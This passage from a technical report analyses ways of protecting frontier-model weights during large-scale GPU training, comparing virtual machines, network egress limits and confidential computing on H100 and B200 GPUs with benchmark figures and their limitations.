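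CUDA graphs might improve both speed and security, because one message can start a recorded sequence of operations. A lab could try to approve each sequence as a unit, though the GPU would still need a way to reject a sequence an attacker had changed. Thiergart and colleagues write that current GPUs have no mechanism to prevent attacks that combine approved operations.

Moving only the orchestration out of the guest would remove one route to the weights. The training program and its libraries would still share the guest with the weights, so an attacker could still exploit flaws in PyTorch, NCCL or the GPU drivers. A lab that rents Azure's H100 machines would also have to run the orchestration on a separate server, because Microsoft doesn't support a second hypervisor inside the guest.

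### Cutting the guests off from outside networks

The draft standard relies more on network isolation than on virtual machines. It would disconnect the whole development and training network from the outside world, and hardware would limit how fast data can leave the Weight Enclaves inside it.

The limit works because models are large. A model with a trillion weights takes up 2 TB at two bytes per weight. The table shows how long an attacker would need to copy it out at different speeds.

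| Outbound speed | Time to copy 2 TB |
|---|---|
| 400 GB/s (the training network of one H100 server) | 5 seconds |
| 1 GB/s | 33 minutes |
| 1 MB/s | 23 days |
| 10 kB/s | More than 6 years |

Thiergart and colleagues leave each organization to choose a speed limit based on the size of its models and the attackers it expects. The limit should hold even if an attacker controls every guest in the enclave and nobody notices. But it offers little protection for small secrets. At 1 MB/s, an attacker could send out 10 MB of source code in 10 seconds.

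Training itself needs little outbound traffic. If each of 10,752 GPUs sent a 1 kB status report every 10 seconds, the total would be about 1.1 MB/s. That would slightly exceed a 1 MB/s limit, but the lab could combine the reports inside the enclave and send out a summary. The draft suggests this kind of processing for outputs in general.

Training on text also needs little inbound traffic. For GPT-3, NVIDIA estimated 3.7 trillion tokens in 8 days. At 4 bytes per token, that is about 15 TB, or an average of 21 MB/s for the entire cluster. A single H100 server can send data over its training network at almost 20,000 times that rate.

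Saved copies of the model are harder to handle. A 50-billion-weight model takes up 100 GB, which would take 28 hours to leave the enclave at 1 MB/s, so the storage has to be inside. On Vela, not all of the storage is local to the training guests. Mohan and colleagues describe a shared file system that runs on other virtual machines and passes the saved copies on to IBM's cloud storage, so that design routinely copies weights out of the guest.

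Slow storage can reduce training speed more than a hypervisor does. When IBM replaced an older shared file system, reading speed rose from about 1 GB/s to 40 GB/s, and language models with 8 and 13 billion weights trained about 10 percent faster. All-reduce benchmarks don't measure storage. A lab that had to build new storage for its enclave could lose more speed to that storage than to virtualization.

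The hypervisor can help with this kind of isolation but isn't essential. The host can set rules in the network card that keep training traffic inside the enclave, as long as the card and the host's software work correctly. The lab would get a stronger barrier by not connecting the training network's switches to anything outside the enclave, which it could also do with bare-metal servers. Traffic between GPUs would still take the same path, so the cloud benchmarks would still apply to it.

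The cloud benchmarks would no longer apply if the lab added a check to the path between GPUs. In Alibaba's tests, peak throughput between GPUs was almost two thirds lower when traffic went through the processor's root complex instead of the direct route. The draft standard does add to the path by requiring encryption on the links between GPUs, and the cloud benchmarks don't measure how that would affect performance.

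The measurements also don't cover training across several sites. The draft confines each enclave to one building and doesn't allow direct network connections between enclaves. Data transfers above the outbound limit would have to be made on encrypted physical media. Thiergart and colleagues say this may make training across sites infeasible, and mention daily exchanges of gradients on such media as a speculative alternative.

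### Can an attacker reach the host through a device?

Passthrough gives the guest direct use of physical hardware, so isolation depends on that hardware as well as on the hypervisor. The network card is a particular concern because ATS lets it cache address translations and send data straight to the GPU.

With ATS on, the IOMMU checks whether a card may send translated requests, but not whether the addresses in them are valid, according to *iommu/vt-d* (Lu, 2023), a proposal by an Intel engineer to other Linux developers. A compromised card could therefore read or change any memory in the server, including the hypervisor's.

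Linux developers had acted on this risk years earlier with a November 2018 patch, *iommu/vt-d* (2018), meant to stop Linux from turning on ATS for devices marked as untrusted. But according to Lu, Linux applies that mark to devices connected through external ports such as Thunderbolt. A network card in an internal slot therefore counts as trusted, even if nobody has examined its firmware.

Lu's proposal would have let administrators bypass an additional list of approved devices and ports in the server's firmware. Engineers from Arm and NVIDIA objected that the firmware tables should describe what the hardware can do, and that anyone with a faulty table should correct it instead of ignoring it. Another Intel engineer explained that part of the list had a security purpose, which was to identify built-in devices fully validated not to misuse translated requests. But Intel's Linux driver didn't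 use it that way and relied on the untrusted mark, as other drivers did. Lu dropped the proposal.

The card creates translated requests, so an attacker in a guest could put a false address in one only by first taking over the card's firmware or finding a flaw in it. The draft standard requires AI chips to reject any firmware that the manufacturer hasn't signed, even when someone with full control of the host tries to load it. A lab that relies on ATS should want the same protection for its network cards.

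Mohan and colleagues at IBM found a more immediate weakness, which let a user with administrator rights in a guest crash the hypervisor through a passed-through GPU. They confirmed the same weakness with storage drives and network cards, and a university group reproduced the result on an academic cloud. The accidental crashes on IBM's development cluster were a separate problem, caused by using an NVIDIA tool to reset the GPUs.

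A crash gives the attacker no data, and with one guest per server it doesn't affect other customers. It could still be useful for sabotage, because losing one server can stop a job on thousands of GPUs. It also shows that passthrough doesn't fully contain what a guest can do to the host. According to Mohan and colleagues, an older type of emulated hardware avoids the problem but limits modern features. The newer type supports Secure Boot, for example, which a lab concerned about security would probably want. IBM was working on fixes with Linux developers and device makers when the paper appeared.

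These weaknesses matter less if orchestration runs in its own guest. That guest needs neither a GPU nor a fast network card, so the lab can give it an emulated network card. An attacker who took over the guest would then have no physical device to misuse, but could still look for flaws in the emulation software.

### When speed depends on more trust

Stellar relies on the network card more than ATS does, because the card's protection domains keep guests apart instead of the IOMMU. Alibaba's driver handles every request to set up a connection or register memory, so it can add further access rules.

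The IOMMU still translates Stellar's requests to main memory, but it isn't involved in transfers to and from GPU memory, which holds the weights during training. This is a serious concern if several guests share a server, but with one guest per server, the card could not expose another guest's weights.

Other changes that bring virtual machines close to bare-metal speed also require a lab to trust more components, but some don't.

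| Change | What it improves | What the lab has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| ATS on the network card | Opens the direct path to the GPU | The card's hardware and firmware |
| Stellar's own address table | Avoids slowdowns from a full translation cache | Alibaba's card and driver |
| A hardware command queue for each guest on GB200 | Removed most of a 12–14% slowdown | The processor to limit each guest to its own memory |
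| Turning off defences against processor flaws | Part of the recovery on NVIDIA's partner's H100 cluster | All software that shares the processor |
| Large memory pages, fixed processor cores, a topology file | Much of IBM's improvement | Nothing new |

A lab should therefore check which settings a benchmark used before treating the result as the slowdown isolation would cause. If the test ran without defences against processor flaws, the lab would have to repeat it with them on. Turning off ATS is harder, because virtual machines on servers with PCIe switches would lose the direct path to the GPU.

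### Is the hypervisor small enough to be a good barrier?

Supporters of virtual machines can reply that even an imperfect hypervisor is much smaller than the software it confines, so it has fewer flaws and is easier to check. The difference in size is probably large but hard to quantify. Nevo's estimate of up to billions of lines covers a leading lab's entire codebase, only part of which runs in a training guest, and Nevo gives no figure for a hypervisor.

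The host can also contain more than a minimal hypervisor. Vela's host includes a Linux kernel, a program that emulates hardware, and networking software that handles routing, address translation and load balancing for many customers. A lab with its own cluster could remove much of the networking software. It could also choose a smaller hypervisor, but IBM's experience suggests that getting the direct path to work on it could take considerable effort.

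Total size matters less than how much of the host an attacker in the guest can reach. A training stack takes in data files, outside libraries and researchers' code, and a flaw in any of them could let an attacker into the guest. From there, the attacker can reach the host only through the hypervisor's own interfaces, the emulated devices and the passed-through hardware. That is a much smaller target, though the hardware is difficult to inspect.

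But a small hypervisor protects the weights only from attackers outside the guest that holds them. If everything runs in one guest, an attacker who breaks into the training stack already has the weights and doesn't need to attack the hypervisor. The hypervisor's small size matters much more when orchestration runs in a separate guest, because an attacker who starts there has to get through either the hypervisor or the narrow set of commands accepted by the guest that holds the weights. The draft standard's rule of running only minimal, approved software next to the weights addresses flaws in the training stack more directly.

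## What does it cost when the hypervisor itself is not trusted?

In tests on a single server with eight current GPUs, training took 11 to 24 percent longer in a confidential virtual machine than in an ordinary one. The slowdown is probably much larger across several servers, because confidential GPUs can't yet use the direct path to the network card, but nobody appears to have published a measurement of it.

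### What a confidential virtual machine hides from the host

An ordinary hypervisor protects the host from its guests, but it can read or change a guest's memory because it controls which physical memory each guest gets. A state attacker who takes over the host, for example by recruiting an administrator, can therefore copy the weights when the training program moves them through main memory, without finding any flaw in the guest.

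A confidential virtual machine takes this access away. The processor encrypts the guest's memory with keys that the hypervisor never has, and it detects tampering with the encrypted data. The host can still shut the guest down. Intel's version is called TDX, and AMD's is called SEV-SNP.

The GPU has to join this protected area, since it holds the weights during training. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, describe how this works on the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and on its successor Blackwell, which includes the B200:

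1. The GPU starts in confidential mode with firmware that NVIDIA has signed.
2. The driver inside the guest and the firmware on the GPU agree on a secret key.
3. The guest checks signed evidence of the GPU's identity and firmware.
4. Only then can programs run on the GPU. The driver and the GPU encrypt the data they exchange, so the host sees only ciphertext.

This protects against a compromised host and against simple physical attacks, such as a probe on the PCIe connection. NVIDIA excludes "sophisticated physical attacks", which a state with people inside the data centre might be able to carry out. Encryption also doesn't stop an attacker inside the guest.

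### Why the direct path disappears

The processor keeps both the hypervisor and devices out of the guest's private memory. The GPU and the guest therefore exchange data through a "bounce buffer", a staging area in main memory that the host can see. To send data to the GPU, the driver encrypts it and puts it in the buffer, and the GPU fetches it and decrypts it into its own memory. Data returning to the guest takes the same steps in reverse.

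Data transfers between the main processor and the GPU are slow in confidential mode because software on the processor does half of the encryption work. Asad and Grunseid (2026) measured about 10 GB/s between the processor and a B200 GPU in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*. Only one processor core at a time handled the encryption for each GPU, so more threads didn't help. The paper also gives a lower figure of 3.5 GB/s, compared with 51.6 GB/s without confidential mode.

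The bounce buffer matters most for traffic between servers. In an operations guide for its confidential GPUs, NVIDIA (2025) lists GPUDirect RDMA as unsupported, and Asad and Grunseid report that confidential mode still blocked it on their B200 server in 2026. A block of gradients for another server would have to take a longer route:

1. The GPU encrypts the block and writes it to the bounce buffer.
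2. The processor decrypts it into the guest's private memory.
3. The network card can't read private memory either, so the processor copies the block to another shared buffer. It has to encrypt the block again to keep it secret from the host and the network.
4. The card sends the block, and the receiving server repeats these steps in reverse.

### What newer hardware changes

A confidential guest with several H100s has to leave the NVLink traffic between them unencrypted. NVIDIA's "Protected PCIe" mode assigns all eight GPUs of a Hopper server to one guest and encrypts only the traffic between the GPUs and the CPU. An attacker who tapped the NVLink connections could read the gradients.

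Blackwell GPUs encrypt NVLink traffic in hardware. Asad and Grunseid found that this encryption cut bandwidth between GPUs by 11 to 18 percent and raised the delay for a small write from 3.7 to 14.5 microseconds. By contrast, a reply in *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, promises encryption at or near full link speed.

Confidential mode also blocks multicast, which lets an NVLink switch deliver the same data to several GPUs. Without multicast, NCCL cannot speed up an all-reduce by summing data inside the switches.

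Trusted device assignment would remove the need for the bounce buffer. Under a standard called TDISP, the guest checks a device and then gives it direct access to private memory, while hardware encrypts the PCIe link. Nertney and Mandakolathur write that the processor, the GPU and any PCIe switch between them must all support it. If the network card supported it as well, GPUDirect RDMA could work inside the protected area. The lab would then have to trust the card too, and data on the network cables would need its own encryption.

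| | H100 | B200 |
|---|---|---|
| Processor to GPU | Encrypted, through a bounce buffer | The same, or directly with TDISP on compatible hardware |
| GPU to GPU over NVLink | Not encrypted with eight GPUs | Encrypted in hardware |
| GPUDirect RDMA between servers | Not supported | Not available in the 2026 tests |

Blackwell's design allowed direct assignment from the start, but Asad and Grunseid report that the necessary hardware and driver support was not yet shipping for their system.

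### Early estimates of training cost

*Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*, the first detailed study of confidential training on several GPUs, found enormous slowdowns, but measured them in an emulation. NVIDIA hadn't yet released a driver for this kind of training, so Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025) wrote their own encryption programs and ran them on the GPUs during ordinary training. When they checked this method against a real confidential H100, training times for language models differed by about 1 percent on average, but the check used a single GPU and so didn't cover encryption between GPUs.

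Encryption is a particular burden for a ring all-reduce. Each GPU has to decrypt the data it receives, add its own numbers and encrypt the sum for the next GPU. The copying phase also needs decryption and encryption at every step, because each pair of GPUs has its own key. With *n* GPUs, the all-reduce takes 2(*n* − 1) steps, so each GPU encrypts or decrypts data 4(*n* − 1) times, which is 12 times with four GPUs and 28 with eight.

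Each training step of GPT-2-XL, a 2019 language model with about 1.5 billion weights, required 142 all-reduces. On four GPUs, each GPU performed 1,704 encryptions or decryptions per step, and the step took 41.6 times as long as it did without encryption. The average across six models was 8.68 times as long. On eight GPUs, GPT-2-XL took 81.8 times as long.

Much of this slowdown came from sending many small messages. When Lee and colleagues grouped the gradients into 400 MB buckets, GPT-2-XL needed only nine transfers, and the slowdown on four GPUs fell to about threefold. Larger buckets had helped IBM's training over TCP for a similar reason.

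These figures are now mainly of historical interest. The encryption programs competed with training for the GPU's computing power, whereas Blackwell encrypts NVLink traffic in dedicated hardware. The GPT-2-XL run also processed only one example per GPU in each step, which left very little computation to overlap with communication.

### Measurements on eight B200s

Asad and Grunseid ran the same jobs on the same server, using real confidential hardware, with confidential mode on and off. Both versions ran in virtual machines, so the slowdown they measured comes on top of any loss from ordinary virtualization.

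The table shows their training results below those of the emulation. A dense model uses all its weights for every token. All-gather and reduce-scatter are the two halves of a ring all-reduce, and some jobs run them separately.

| GPUs | Model | Main collective | Step time with encryption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, emulated | GPT-2-XL | All-reduce, default buckets | 41.6 times as long |
| 4, emulated | GPT-2-XL | All-reduce, 400 MB buckets | 3 times as long |
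| 2, emulated | GPT-2-XL, weights split across GPUs | All-gather and reduce-scatter | 21% longer |
| 8 B200 | 41B dense, 16-bit numbers | All-reduce | 13% longer |
| 8 B200 | 41B dense, 8-bit numbers | All-reduce | 24% longer |
| 8 B200 | 43B mixture-of-experts | All-to-all | 11% longer |

The paper's summary reports a training overhead of 10 to 13 percent and leaves out the 24 percent result. Both authors work at Confidential.ai, a company that presumably benefits if the overhead of confidential computing looks low. They don't report repeat runs for training.

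The paper attributes the whole slowdown to encrypted communication between GPUs and calls it a hardware floor, meaning that software can't remove it. Its own measurements make this doubtful. In a test on four B200s, all-reduce throughput fell from 185 to 156 GB/s, a loss of 16 percent, although the paper prints 10. At that rate, even a job that only communicated would take just 19 percent longer, less than the 24 percent slowdown measured with 8-bit numbers. To explain the 13 percent slowdown, communication would have to take up about 70 percent of the step, with no computation to hide it. ByteDance reported 32 percent for all communication in one of its mixture-of-experts models.

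The all-reduce test may understate the loss. It reached 185 GB/s without encryption, far below the 481 GB/s that Microsoft's engineers measured on eight older H100s with the NVLink switches doing the sums. If the B200 test didn't use that feature either with or without encryption, it couldn't show how much losing the feature slows all-reduce.

Another possible cause is the time needed to start each GPU operation. In confidential mode, the CPU sends its commands to the GPU over an encrypted channel. This raised the launch time on one GPU from 3.5 to 15.7 microseconds, and with eight GPUs in the guest each launch took about 31 microseconds. The 16-bit dense model took 1.85 seconds longer per step. If the GPUs had to wait for every launch, 60,000 to 150,000 launches per step would account for all of that added time.

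Software can reduce this loss by making fewer launches. Asad and Grunseid simulated the work of generating text with a language model and found that confidential mode made each step 2.41 times as long. When they recorded the whole step in a CUDA graph, it took 1.04 times as long. When they ran real models, the loss was 30 to 40 percent on standard software and 1 to 3 percent with suitable settings. They don't report a similar comparison for training.

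Even without confidential mode, the 8-bit job was slower than the 16-bit one, at 14.5 seconds per step against 13.95. Engineers use 8-bit numbers to speed up training, so this suggests the job was poorly tuned and the 24 percent figure may not be typical.

Even the lower figures are well above the loss from ordinary passthrough. IBM's tuned virtual machines stayed within about 5 percent of bare metal on 32 GPUs, and Azure's GPT-3 job took about 2 percent longer than NVIDIA's on more than 10,000 GPUs. If a cluster of 100,000 GPUs took 13 percent longer per step, it would lose the work of about 11,500 GPUs.

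### What might happen across several servers

A rough calculation suggests that the loss between servers could be far larger than the loss inside one. The example is a model with 8 billion weights and 16 GB of gradients. The eight GPUs in each server first sum their gradients over NVLink, which leaves each GPU with a 2 GB share to combine with the other servers. In a large ring, each GPU then sends almost 4 GB through its network card. The table shows how long that takes at different network speeds.

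| Path | Speed per GPU | Time to send 4 GB |
|---|---|---|
| Direct, with a 400 Gb/s network card | 50 GB/s | 0.08 seconds |
| Bounce buffer, higher measurement | 10 GB/s | 0.4 seconds |
| Bounce buffer, lower measurement | 3.5 GB/s | 1.1 seconds |

At 10 GB/s, collective throughput between servers falls by 80 percent. A job that spends 10 percent of its step on exposed network communication would take 40 percent longer, and one that spends 25 percent would take twice as long. The slowdown could be greater, because some communication that had overlapped with computation would become exposed. The calculation also leaves out the second round of encryption for the network and assumes that sending and receiving don't compete for the same processor core.

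IBM's comparison of TCP with GPUDirect RDMA had similar results. TCP had about a fifth of the peak throughput, and language models typically trained at half speed over it, but a large batch avoided most of the loss. A lab could do the same here by giving each GPU more computation between exchanges.

Neither comparison replaces a measurement of training across servers. Asad and Grunseid explicitly left traffic between servers out of their tests, and Lee and colleagues stopped at eight GPUs. The dense B200 jobs also split one model across all eight GPUs, so they didn't include the exchange of gradients between copies of a model, the traffic that most often crosses the network in a large job.

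Finding the cause of a slowdown would be harder too. Confidential mode turns off the GPU's performance counters and makes its usual timers unreliable, because an attacker could use them to infer what the GPU is doing. An early test by Asad and Grunseid showed a 16 percent loss on a workload that actually lost 2 percent, because earlier programs had left the GPU in a bad state. They had to restart the system between runs to get reliable results. Blackwell and Hopper GPUs have a development mode with the counters on, but a lab couldn't use it for a run it wanted to protect.

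### What clouds offer at the end of 2026

Several clouds now offer confidential GPUs, but they have announced less about connecting them into a training cluster. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) notes that Google Cloud documents confidential virtual machines with H100s. NVIDIA's *Trusted Computing Solutions Release Notes* from August 2025 list general support for one Blackwell B200 per confidential guest. NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for confidential containers, which run inside small virtual machines, now also list guests with several B200s.

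NVIDIA extended its confidential computing support to Grace Blackwell racks and eight-GPU Rubin servers in October 2026, according to *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026), an article from the Chinese news outlet Jiemian (界面新闻). The article lists Azure, CoreWeave, Nebius and Nscale among the clouds that support NVIDIA's confidential computing, but it doesn't specify which GPUs each of them offers in this mode. It also doesn't mention GPUDirect RDMA or trusted device assignment.

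The same announcement introduced Confidential Bare Metal, which NVIDIA aims at developers of frontier models. A developer rents a dedicated server and controls all the software on it, while the hardware keeps the cloud provider from reading the model. Google Cloud is extending support for Confidential Bare Metal to A4X Max, its bare-metal GB300 servers.

This option protects against a different attacker. According to NVIDIA, the trusted area excludes the owner of the infrastructure but includes the lab's own host software and administrators. A state that broke into the cloud company would still face the encryption, but it could get around it by taking over the lab's host operating system. The lab would still need a confidential virtual machine to protect the weights from that host.
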